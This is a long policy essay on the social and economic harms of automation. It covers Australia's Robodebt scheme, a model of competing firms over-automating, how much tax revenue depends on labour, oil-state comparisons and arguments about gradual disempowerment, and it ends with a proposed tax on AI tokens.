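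The commission found that during Robodebt, some temporary staff felt unprepared for the work and some permanent staff feared they were giving recipients wrong information. Officials held early meetings about the scheme without taking minutes. In-house lawyers left advice in draft, and those who doubted income averaging found that their department's culture discouraged them from questioning it. The Attorney-General's Department notes that this testimony may not represent every employee's experience.

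Robodebt is better evidence that managers can stop using an agency's expertise than that automation destroys it. Officers saw the errors and reported them, and the department could recalculate Masterton's debt once she sued, which suggests that it could still review cases. The commission had no measurement of how well staff worked before and after automation, and did not show that they had lost this ability. If the scheme had run longer, the department might have lost the staff who remembered the old process, but that is an inference.

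Suppose an agency needs 100 people who can review cases by hand, and each experienced reviewer can train four others in a year. If 20 reviewers remain, the agency can reach 100 in one year. If only four remain, it needs two years. Keeping the other 16 at $100,000 each costs $1.6 million a year. Suppose the extra year without enough reviewers would let through 40,000 false debts that each did $3,000 of harm, for a total of $120 million. Keeping the 16 is then worthwhile if the chance of needing them in any year is above 1.3%. If the chance is lower, letting them go and retraining later is cheaper. But an agency that expects to compensate one victim in 50 would count only $2.4 million of the harm, and would let the reviewers go unless it expected to need them in two years out of three.

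Records are harder to replace than staff, because employers may have closed and recipients may have thrown away their payslips. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government eventually reduced to zero every debt that involved averaging. This probably cancelled some real debts too, but finding them would have meant reconstructing people's earnings fortnight by fortnight. Individual assessment can also be slow. Under the second settlement, people who choose a fixed payment are expected to receive it by March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

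Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, makes the much stronger claim that lost capacity can become impossible to recover. In his model, each crisis diverts analysts from long-term work, and once an institution's capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it can't compete for money with emergencies and AI systems. His simulations reach that point within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people retain some means of contesting decisions. These dates come from the model's assumptions, not from observing any institution. Robodebt doesn't support the claim that such losses are irreversible, since the department ended averaging within weeks of the legal advice that left it no choice.

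### Was the policy to blame, or the automation?

In *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (Centre for Augmented Reasoning, 2023), Anton van den Hengel, a professor who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, blames people for Robodebt. He points out that the inquiry found that automation had applied ordinary human decisions on a large scale, and that no AI was involved.

Much of the evidence supports him. Officials chose averaging before the online system existed, and the department used averaging in a manual version of the program from July 2015 to July 2016. Senior officials knew of legal objections and concealed them. The scheme would still have been unlawful if human clerks had applied the same rule, and the manual step added in 2017 did not make it lawful.

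Clerks could not have billed so many people. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, reviewing the files of the 381,000 people who later received refunds would have taken 19 years. Under the old process, officers also asked employers for the real income figure, so many of them would have seen that the averaged one was wrong. The commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm".

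The two causes are also hard to separate because the policy depended on automation. To achieve the promised savings, the department had to do without officers in most cases, and without them it could establish fortnightly income only by asking recipients or averaging. I think the unlawful policy better explains why the individual debts were wrong, and automation better explains why there were so many.

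Better software, such as an AI system that could read payslips, might have avoided the error by finding that the student earned nothing while on benefit. But an agency that counted every debt as a saving would have had little reason to buy that system instead of one that produced more debts. With fixed rules, an outsider who knew the formula could at least work through a case on paper and find the mistake. The commission warned that more complex AI could do greater damage, partly because people would find it harder to trace the source of a failure.

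### Testing whether staff could still do the work

The commission wanted agencies to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and to give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Other recommendations, meant to rebuild expertise, included a training college inside Services Australia, time in front-line jobs for senior managers and better records of important decisions. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia.

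The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed an audit body that would examine a system's technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use, but not whether staff could still do the job without the system. An AI tool could therefore pass on every listed point while the people supposed to check it lost the ability to do so.

The department's 2014 comparison suggests how an auditor could test this. Each year, staff would decide a few hundred randomly chosen cases from the original records without seeing the system's answers. Someone with access to employers' payroll data would then establish the correct results. From the system's errors, the auditor could estimate how many people it was harming, including those who never complained. The staff's errors would indicate whether anyone could take over from the system. Testing 400 cases at $500 each would cost $200,000 a year, about 0.02%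 of what Robodebt cost to run and unwind. An agency that counts only savings would still record that as a loss, so the auditor would need the power to require the test.

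## Competing firms that replace staff and shrink their own market

When a company replaces staff with AI, it saves their wages, but the former staff have less to spend. Some of that spending would have come back to the company, but most would have gone to other businesses.

Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University modelled this problem in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). Their main conclusion, according to TMCnet's *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap"* (2026), a copy of the university's announcement, is that competition can push firms to automate until both owners and workers are worse off than if all firms had shown restraint. NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap* reports that Tsoukalas warned against reading the paper as a prophecy that AI will crash the economy.

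### What a firm gains and loses by automating a task

In the model, *N* identical firms share one market equally. A task costs a firm the wage *w* if a person does it and *c* if AI does it, so automating the task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The displaced worker recovers a fraction η of her old pay from a new job, benefits or other income. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' total sales by

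ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

The firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest.

Firms don't automate everything, because some tasks are harder to hand over than others. Once a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs *ka*, where *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. The firm stops when this cost equals what it gains from the task, *s* − ℓ/*N*, so it automates a share

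*a* = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count all of ℓ and stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. This is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k* lower than the level they reach when each firm chooses separately.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3 and *k* is 1. Each automated task saves 0.7 and removes 0.35 in sales. The table shows the result for a firm with 100 tasks, whose wage bill was 100 before AI.

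| | Share of tasks automated | Change in the firm's profit | Income of its present and former workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| All firms decide together | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Two competitors | 52.5% | +4.6 | 63.3 |
| Ten competitors | 66.5% | +1.2 | 53.5 |
| Very many competitors | 70% | 0 | 51 |

When very many firms compete, lost sales cancel everything they save by replacing staff. The workers lose almost half their income, and the owners are no richer.

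The 35% rate is best only for owners. Workers lose 0.7 for each automated task, so a planner who valued a dollar of workers' income as highly as a dollar of profit would automate nothing in this example. This calculation leaves out any benefit from cheaper goods, which is a serious omission.

### Why seeing the problem doesn't stop it

Suppose ten firms have all stopped at 35%, and one of them then goes to 66.5%. Its profit rises by 5.0, while its nine rivals lose 1.1 each, or 9.9 in total. Every firm has the same incentive, but if all ten go to 66.5%, each gains 1.2 instead of 6.1. If one firm stays at 35% while the others go ahead, its profit is 3.8 lower than before AI.

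In the formula, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so predicting their behaviour correctly gives it no reason to change its own. The problem is starkest when AI is only slightly cheaper than people and costs nothing to integrate. If AI costs 0.9 per task, each task a firm automates saves it 0.1 and loses it 0.035 in sales, so all ten firms automate everything. Each firm then saves 10 in costs but loses 35 in sales.

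Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai* compares this idea to two older ones. Marx argued that competition forces firms into choices that damage the system they depend on, and Keynes that a wage cut which helps one business reduces demand if every business makes it. The economist James Crotty combined these ideas and described "competitively coerced investment", in which firms spend heavily on a technology they may think overrated because they fear what happens if their rivals get it first.

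More competitors make the problem worse because each bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist bears all of them and would stop replacing staff at 35%. This is a weak argument for monopoly, which harms customers in other ways. Even a monopolist also ignores the money its former workers would have spent in other industries.

Cheaper AI leads firms to automate a larger share of tasks, but it raises the share that would be best for them as a group by the same amount, so the gap between the two stays the same. AI that produces more per task widens the gap, because each firm automates further in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, and those gains cancel out when all of them do it.

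Unlike most of the other harms, this one consists entirely of changes in prices and incomes. Yet the prices a firm pays when it automates do not include the harm to its rivals. The firm's own accounts show a saving of 0.7. With ten firms, each rival loses 0.035 in revenue and cannot trace the loss to a particular layoff.

### Which policies change the decision

A Pigouvian tax would charge a firm ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) per automated task for the sales its rivals lose. With ten firms, the charge is 0.315. A firm then gains 0.7 − 0.035 − 0.315 = 0.35 from each task before integration costs, so it stops automating at 35% of tasks.

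Who benefits from the tax depends on where the revenue goes. Each firm pays 11.0. If the government returned the money to the firms in equal shares, each would gain 6.1. If it gave the money to workers as a fixed payment, their income would be 86.5 instead of 53.5, and they would spend half the payment on the firms' goods. Each firm would then gain 0.6, compared with 1.2 without the tax. For both workers and firms to be better off than without the tax, the government would have to return just over a tenth of the revenue to the firms. Falk and Tsoukalas think it is probably best to combine payments to displaced workers in the short run with retraining for the longer run. Successful retraining would raise η and so reduce the tax needed later.

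The other policies in the paper do little to change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A universal basic income increases sales by the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so it raises living standards without changing the firm's choice. A 30% tax on profits leaves owners with 70% of whatever they make, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. Giving workers a share of the profits helps slightly, because they spend some of it in the same market. But even if the ten firms gave their workers all the profits, the firms would still automate 63.6% of tasks.

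Voluntary agreements fail because a firm gains by leaving. If one of the ten firms abandoned an agreement to stop at 35%, its gain would rise from 6.1 to 10.0, even after the other nine adjusted their plans. Rivals also can't easily see how much of its work a firm has automated, and competition authorities might regard the agreement as a cartel. Coase's farmer had one cattle-raiser to bargain with, whereas here every firm harms every other. A firm's own staff can bargain for severance pay, which reduces the lost spending, but the rivals that lose sales are not part of that negotiation.

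An early version of the paper's abstract claimed that "only" a Pigouvian tax can correct the problem. The later version, which Unpopular Front quotes, omits "only". This weaker claim is easier to defend, because paying firms 0.315 for every task they leave to a person would have the same effect on their decisions as the tax, though taxpayers would have to fund the payments.

Such a tax would be hard to run. TMCnet reports that the economists warn a tax in one country alone could push automation offshore. A tax office would also have to know which tasks a firm had automated. Payroll records might show this for a company that dismisses staff, but not for a start-up that never hired any. A tax on all use of AI would be easier to collect, but firms would also pay it on AI that helps their staff do more.

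### Does the spending disappear?

The basic model leaves out what owners do with their profits. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) makes the general objection, though in reply to a different piece, an imagined crisis of 2028 by the firm Citrini Research, in which AI produces output that never circulates through the economy. It argues that every dollar of output is somebody's income. If less of it goes to workers, more goes to owners, who spend some and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment such as data centres.

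In an extension, Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend part of their profits on the firms' goods. If owners in the example spend half, ten firms automate 63.6% of tasks instead of 66.5%. If they spend nine-tenths, the firms automate 51.6%. The first tasks a firm automates save 0.7 each, so owners who spend half of that fully replace the 0.35 of lost sales. The last tasks cost so much to integrate that automating them leaves owners little extra to spend.

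The model also covers only one industry. TMCnet says the model's creators consider this cautious, since in a larger economy layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. But money that owners spend or invest in other industries also adds to sales. A single-industry model could therefore understate or overstate the problem, depending on how much less the owners spend than the workers would have.

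A more basic doubt is whether rival firms' losses are a social cost. Firms in the model always sell everything they make, so when customers have less to spend, prices fall and customers still get the same goods. Customers gain what rival firms lose, so the loss is a pecuniary externality, which Pigou would not have counted as a social cost. Falk and Tsoukalas leave out the customers' gain because they measure profits and incomes in money. They acknowledge this omission for the case where AI produces more per task than people do, but prices also fall in the basic model.

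Society can still lose if the displaced worker's time is put to less productive use. Suppose the 0.3 she recovers is her pay in a less productive job. AI now does her old task using resources worth 0.3, and she produces 0.3 elsewhere, so society gains nothing, and it loses once the cost of integration is included. The firm saves 0.7, but she loses the same amount in income. Firms may therefore automate too much even if the fall in demand is harmless, and the size of the excess depends on what displaced workers do next.

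### What happens to the displaced workers

The next table varies η and keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Share of old pay that displaced workers recover | Best rate for owners | Rate that ten firms choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 65% |
| 30% | 35% | 66.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 68% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 80% | 71% |

In the last row, displaced workers move to better-paid jobs and spend more. Each firm receives only a tenth of the extra sales that its own automation creates, so the firms automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

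Falk and Tsoukalas think the upper rows are more realistic. They cite a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan that found large, lasting earnings losses among displaced workers. Earlier technologies eventually created new jobs for people, but AI may learn the new jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them.

Economic Forces is more optimistic, and gives the example of bank tellers, whose number rose after cash machines arrived because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. It also points to comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as people at coding and ten times as good at caring for patients. AI gives up ten units of coding for each unit of care it provides, whereas a person gives up only one, so it makes sense to leave the care to people. This argument shows that people will have useful work, but not that it will pay as well as their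 old jobs. If companies can cheaply run more AI, few will pay a carer much more than the AI would cost.

Wages may also fall as displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which makes automation less attractive. If the wage in the example drops from 1 to 0.8, ten firms automate 47.2% of tasks and the gap narrows from 31.5 to 25.2 percentage points. The gap closes completely only as the wage approaches 0.3, the cost of AI, and at that wage people who still have jobs are poor too.

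The best evidence against the more pessimistic rows comes from *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of output. If automation raises output per hour from 100 to 120 and cuts labour's share from 60% to 54%, the wage rises from 60 to 64.8. Autor and Kausik estimate that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined. They attribute 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

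If AI has the same effect, other workers' gains could make up for what displaced workers stop spending. But the American data end in 2019, before generative AI, and an average hourly wage doesn't count people without work. Autor and Kausik add that some workers could lose even as the average rises, and that wages would fall if labor's share of income fell because firms had gained market power.

This uncertainty weakens the case for the full tax. If displaced workers recover all their old pay, the full tax of 0.315 makes firms automate too little and costs each firm 5.0 per 100 tasks, even if the government returns the revenue. Each firm loses the same amount if there is no tax and workers recover only 30% of their old pay. A government that considers the two cases equally likely would do better with about half the full tax.

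### What the job figures show so far

Demand for labour had not generally collapsed by mid-2026. The American payroll study that showed fewer young people in exposed occupations found no widespread job losses up to June. IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* reports that advertisements for software engineers on the jobs website Indeed were up 11% on the year in early 2026. This is evidence against a collapse in one of the most exposed occupations, but one year's rise doesn't show how demand compares with the years before AI.

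Companies' announcements are a poor guide to how many workers AI has replaced. Planet Earth and Beyond's blog post *Our AI Fears Have Been Confirmed* quotes the consultancy Oxford Economics as finding that firms "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale". It suggests that some firms blame AI for layoffs that have other causes.

None of this refutes the model, which predicts serious damage only if AI displaces many more people than it has so far. If firms automated 2% of their tasks, sales in the example would fall by 0.7% of the original wage bill, a drop hard to distinguish from an ordinary dip in trade. TMCnet says the paper identifies a structural vulnerability, not an active crisis.

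Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, modeled how bad the damage could get across the American economy. In the model, layoffs reduce spending, which squeezes profits and pushes firms to automate more, while new tasks for people counteract this. Chen ran it 2,000 times with different assumptions. In the middle case, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. The 14% depends on the ranges Chen chose for the assumptions, so it isn't a forecast. Chen also makes the spiral stronger by assuming that owners spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar, although the studies cited put the figure at 30 to 40 cents.

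Chen also compared 22 groups of American occupations. Wages grew more slowly in the groups exposed to AI between 2019 and 2023, but this was already true between 2015 and 2019, and the additional slowdown could be due to chance. Employment growth showed no clear link with exposure. Firms may first respond to AI by not filling vacancies, which is harder to see in the statistics than dismissals.

The paper lists eleven signs to watch and says what would count against each. One is a prediction about pay and unemployment in occupations exposed to AI, which fails if wages there grow faster than elsewhere through 2028 or if unemployment is lower. Another is a fall in spending that starts among high earners. The top fifth of American earners account for roughly 59% of consumer spending, by Chen's central estimate, and many do office work that AI could take over.

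Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries with many competitors, such as customer support, where profits fall while firms lay off large numbers of people. Profits can also fall because competition makes firms pass their savings on to customers, so researchers would need to check whether the people who lost income had cut their spending.

The most useful figure to measure would be η. Researchers could estimate it from tax records by comparing what people earn two or three years after AI takes over their work with the earnings of similar people whose employers kept them on. If the displaced workers earn as much as before, a tax would have little lost spending to correct. If they recover only 30% of their lost income, governments would have evidence of the problem before it became large enough to appear in national sales figures.

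## Oil states and the bargaining power that work gives citizens

Even if all workers who lost their jobs to AI recovered their full pay, so that rival firms lost no sales, those workers would still lose bargaining power. A government that no longer needs their work has less reason to listen to them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them, and that AI could end this need. The argument is hard to test because no society has ever run without the work of most of its people. The closest cases are countries whose governments get most of their revenue from oil.

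### Labour, taxes and soldiers

People influence a government deliberately when they vote or protest, but Kulveit and colleagues think the government's dependence on them may matter more. Governments need people to run the economy, staff offices, pay taxes and fight, and even dictators need people to staff their police. A state competing with its neighbours needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave it reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues take this view partly from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly.

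Armies and police forces restrain a government in two ways. Soldiers may overthrow a government that badly mistreats the part of the population they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grows. Automating an office also removes officials who might object, as compliance staff did over Australia's false welfare debts.

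In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue, crime falls and public services improve, but citizens find it harder to change what the government does. In the worse outcome, states pursue their own survival and treat citizens as a nuisance or a threat. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, since AI systems would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. There is no historical evidence about that last step, but there is some about whether governments that need their citizens less also serve them less.

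### What a wage leaves out

A wage pays a worker for what she produces. It doesn't pay her for helping to make workers in general hard to ignore.

Suppose a government gives its million workers public services because it needs their work. The services are worth $2,000 a year to each worker and cost $1,000 per worker to provide. If every worker contributes equally to the workers' bargaining power, replacing one with AI means the million lose services worth $2,000 a year in total, or 0.2 cents each. Suppose also that one employer could replace a worker, pay her a pension that fully makes up for her lost wages, and still save $500 a year. Both would agree to the deal. The government also saves $1,000 a year on services, so the gains come to $1,500 and the losses to $2,000. Society is $500 a year worse off, even though neither the employer nor the worker acted against their own interests.

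Workers are unlikely to lose bargaining power evenly as AI takes over jobs. A strike by 95% of workers may stop an economy as surely as a strike by all of them, so the first job losses might not reduce workers' influence at all, while later ones might reduce it a great deal. The effects of early job losses would then be a poor guide to the effects of later ones.

Wages do include whatever workers win by threatening to strike. This makes the problem worse, because the more they win, the more an employer saves by replacing them.

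### A strike over automated ports

American dockworkers have used their bargaining power against automation. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas, the union's first coastwide strike since 1977. They returned to work after three days, when employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years. The two sides postponed the question of automation until January.

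In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side. Employers and the union reached an agreement on 8 January 2025, a week before the deadline for another strike, and almost 99% of voting members approved it in February. The contract, which runs to September 2030, bars fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce some semi-automated cranes but must hire workers alongside them.

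The machines in dispute were mostly remote-controlled or rule-based, but the same tactics could work against AI. Dockworkers are unusually well placed to use them, since a few tens of thousands of people handle much of a continent's trade and nobody can replace them at short notice. A freelance translator who stops work causes only a brief inconvenience to a few clients. The dockworkers were also bargaining for themselves, and importers and their customers will bear some of the cost.

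The dockworkers' raise also made the machines more attractive to employers, because it takes the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour. Over 2,000 hours a year, a machine that removes one job would save $126,000 in basic pay instead of $78,000. The contract protects the jobs until 2030, but the union's ability to renew that protection depends on whether it can still close the ports.

### How much tax revenue rests on work

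Labour taxes, including social contributions, supplied 51.5% of tax revenue in the European Union in 2024, while consumption taxes supplied 26.8% and capital taxes 21.6% (European Commission, 2026). Across the rich countries of the OECD, corporate income tax brought in only 11.9% of revenue in 2023 (OECD, 2025). Governments have recently come to rely more on workers for revenue. Labour's share of EU tax revenue was up from 51.1% in 2023 to 51.5% in 2024, and social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 OECD countries in 2024 (OECD, 2025).

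Automation could reverse this. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate that EU countries tax labour income at 37.0% and capital income at 19.6%, so moving €100 from wages to profits costs the state €17.40. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private industry and 2.5% in public services. The economy grows by 12%, but if public services grow with demand, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of GDP.

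The same scenario would lower labour's share of income from 52% to about 47%, which would hardly change who pays for the state. The next table shows how that fall and larger ones would affect the EU's revenue if average tax rates on each kind of income and on consumption stayed the same.

| Labour's share of income | Labour's share of tax revenue | Tax revenue relative to the economy (2024 = 100) |
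|---|---|---|
| 52% (actual) | 51.5% | 100 |
| 47% | 48% | 97 |
| 26% | 30% | 86 |
| 10% | 13% | 77 |

Even if labour's share of income halved, workers would still supply nearly a third of government revenue. A European government would have little financial reason to neglect them until AI had gone far beyond what Bastani and colleagues model.

The results also depend on government choices. If public services stay at their present level while the economy grows, the deficit falls by 1.5% of output instead of rising. That option disappears if foreigners supply the extra capital, because much of the income then leaves the country before the government can tax it.

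### Governments that live on oil

In *The Rentier State* (1987), Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea of the *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens' work. Few people in such a country produce the income, and the government receives most of it. The government's main economic task is to hand out money, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in how it raises money. It can also buy the loyalty of the people it most needs.

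Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states' democracy scores with their reliance on oil exports from 1971 to 1997, allowing for income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. States that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Ross found some support for three explanations. The first two are that oil governments tax little and spend freely, and that they can afford more repression. The third, which is closest to the fear about AI, is that their people are slower to move into the industrial and service jobs that give workers bargaining power.

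The weakness of this comparison is that oil-rich countries may have been less democratic for other reasons. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose. They found no such pattern and, if anything, resources seemed to favour democracy slightly.

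Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that for most of this long period, until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. They argued that the harmful effect appeared once governments took control of that profit. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a shorter period and so brings back some of the uncertainty that Haber and Menaldo wanted to remove.

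If they are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that owned or heavily taxed the leading AI companies would resemble a modern oil state. A government whose citizens pay licence fees to a foreign AI company would lose its revenue from workers without replacing it, leaving it poor and still dependent on its people.

Oil governments also differ greatly in how they treat their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had natural resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to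 the threats rulers face, since those who fear a revolt have a reason to share the money.

Norway is the usual example of an oil state that stayed democratic. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies. But Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so we can't learn from Norway what happens to a democracy that doesn't need its people's labour.

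The Gulf states are evidence against the simple theory that people's power depends on how much the economy needs their work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants do most of the work, and the economies would stop without them. But migrants can't vote, the government can deport them, and they have little influence because they can't easily organise or refuse to work. Citizens receive generous benefits even though their labour matters much less. Economic need therefore gives people power only when they can safely withhold what they provide.

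### Did rulers share power because they needed workers?

In 1830 and 1831, English farm labourers rioted over low pay and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The main issue in the 1831 general election was whether to reform Parliament. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of 244 English constituencies and found that places with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform. The Great Reform Act, which extended the vote, passed in 1832.

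The people who voted in 1831 were a small, mostly propertied minority, so this is stronger evidence that the powerful shared power out of fear than that they did so because they needed the labourers' work. The Act also gave the vote mainly to better-off householders, and most farm labourers did not get it until 1884.

Schooling has a similar history. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Agustina Paglayan finds that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars, and argues that they wanted to teach people who had frightened them to obey. Kulveit and colleagues cite her to support the claim that states taught their people because they depended on them, which is a more flattering motive than the one she gives.

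On this evidence, citizens' power to disrupt mattered at least as much as their power to produce. That shifts the danger from AI that does people's jobs towards AI that polices them. A government whose soldiers were obedient machines could ignore riots as well as strikes. If police and soldiers remain human, people without jobs might keep more influence than the economic argument implies.

### The intelligence curse

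Drago and Laine use "intelligence curse" for what they expect once AI can replace most labour. Companies and states will earn their money from AI, so they will stop investing in people because it brings no return. On this view, governments would have no economic reason to pay for schools, even though parents will always prefer a human teacher.

They expect the curse to be stronger than the one that comes with oil, because AI will not run out. The prospect of oil running out gives a country such as Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. Oil states also still need human officials and soldiers. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens might also fall behind competitors that did not.

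Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives, but think incentives win in the long run. In one of their examples, from ancient warfare, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could arm itself with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to equip whole armies, and power and wealth became more widely spread. Cases like this show that technology can change who holds power. But much else changed over the centuries they cover, so they are weak evidence of how fast such a shift would happen now or whether a modern democracy could prevent it.

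Drago and Laine suggest watching for a warning sign: state revenue that looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo than the OECD average. This test is weak, because Norway and Congo each get about a third of their revenue from natural resources, yet their citizens live very differently. A better sign would be a government that spent less on schools and health as its AI revenue rose, without voters having asked it to.

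### Would votes and courts survive?

Many citizens who don't work already have political influence. Pensioners in rich countries pay little tax on labour and no army would conscript them, but governments are often afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. A constitution also doesn't lapse when the conditions that produced it disappear. Judges can enforce rights against a government that would prefer to ignore them, and any politician who wants to abolish elections has to persuade many other people to cooperate.

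This is the best reason to doubt that people who lose their jobs would quickly lose their rights, but it has limits. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, so they have allies who could stop the economy by refusing to work. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its voters when hardly any of them have that power. Courts can protect rights only if officials and police carry out their rulings. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws that neither they nor the voters fully understand.

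*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that democracy has ever held economic power to account. It observes that the people with the most political influence today are probably not paying their fair share of tax. If so, influence already depends more on wealth than on the revenue a person contributes. That supports the fear that AI companies' owners will gain power, but it weakens the claim that citizens are represented because they pay tax.

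The comparison with oil is also flawed because many oil states were poor, newly independent or already autocratic when the money arrived, and their rulers used it to stay in power. Rich democracies would already have experienced courts, a free press and voters used to removing governments when AI arrived. Alaska is perhaps a closer match than Equatorial Guinea. Its government has relied largely on oil revenue for decades and abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and it remains a democracy. But Alaska is part of a larger country whose constitution and courts its governor can't change, and most of its adults have jobs.

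Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that scenarios of gradual decline leave out most of what societies do. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each change reinforces the next, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this is implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and their resistance can slow a technology or redirect it. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds. He expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

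The dockworkers fit his account well. They struck over machines that most of their ports had not yet installed, and won. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They don't say how strong the resistance or the companies' influence would be. They list as a research question the thresholds beyond which people could no longer recover their influence, so nobody can yet say what observation would show that a country had crossed one.

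Jedlička's criticism makes the predicted slide less certain but the future no safer, since he thinks major social conflict is a likely alternative. His argument also depends on when people resist. Resistance works best while they still have work to withhold, but a slow loss of bargaining power may not alarm them until much of it is gone.

### Taxing AI by the token

If taxes on work no longer fund the state, governments could tax AI instead. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a *token tax* in *Position*, a surcharge on the tokens (short pieces of text) that a model processes for a customer. At a 10% rate, a provider that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax. It would first try to verify the count from outside the model, then use a standard charge based on average use, and inspect the model itself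 only as a last resort.

The tax would go to the country where people use the model, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue, an advantage over a tax on robots. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a robot tax is easy to collect but reaches only physical machines, while the lasting profits belong to owners of AI software, who can book them abroad. A levy on those profits, paid directly to citizens, produced the lowest inequality in the simulation. Irwin and colleagues have not solved how to tax people who run a model on their own computers, where no cloud company counts the tokens.

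The proposed token tax would fall only on final consumers, to avoid discouraging businesses from investing in AI. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would not pay it, so the tax would not weaken the company's incentive to replace them. Exempting businesses also limits the revenue. In the table above, halving labour's share of income lowers tax revenue by about 14%. In the EU, where taxes come to 39.4% of GDP, that would be a loss of about 5.5% of GDP. To make up this loss with a 10% token tax, consumers would have to spend more than half of GDP on AI services.

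A higher rate or a broader tax could raise enough. Irwin and colleagues hope that such a tax would also protect citizens from losing influence, and want governments to adopt it before those governments lose interest in their people. As support, they claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. A more serious problem is that a token tax would make the state depend on AI revenue, as oil states depend on oil. The tax would replace the money that workers used to pay, but the government would no longer lose revenue when a worker stopped working.

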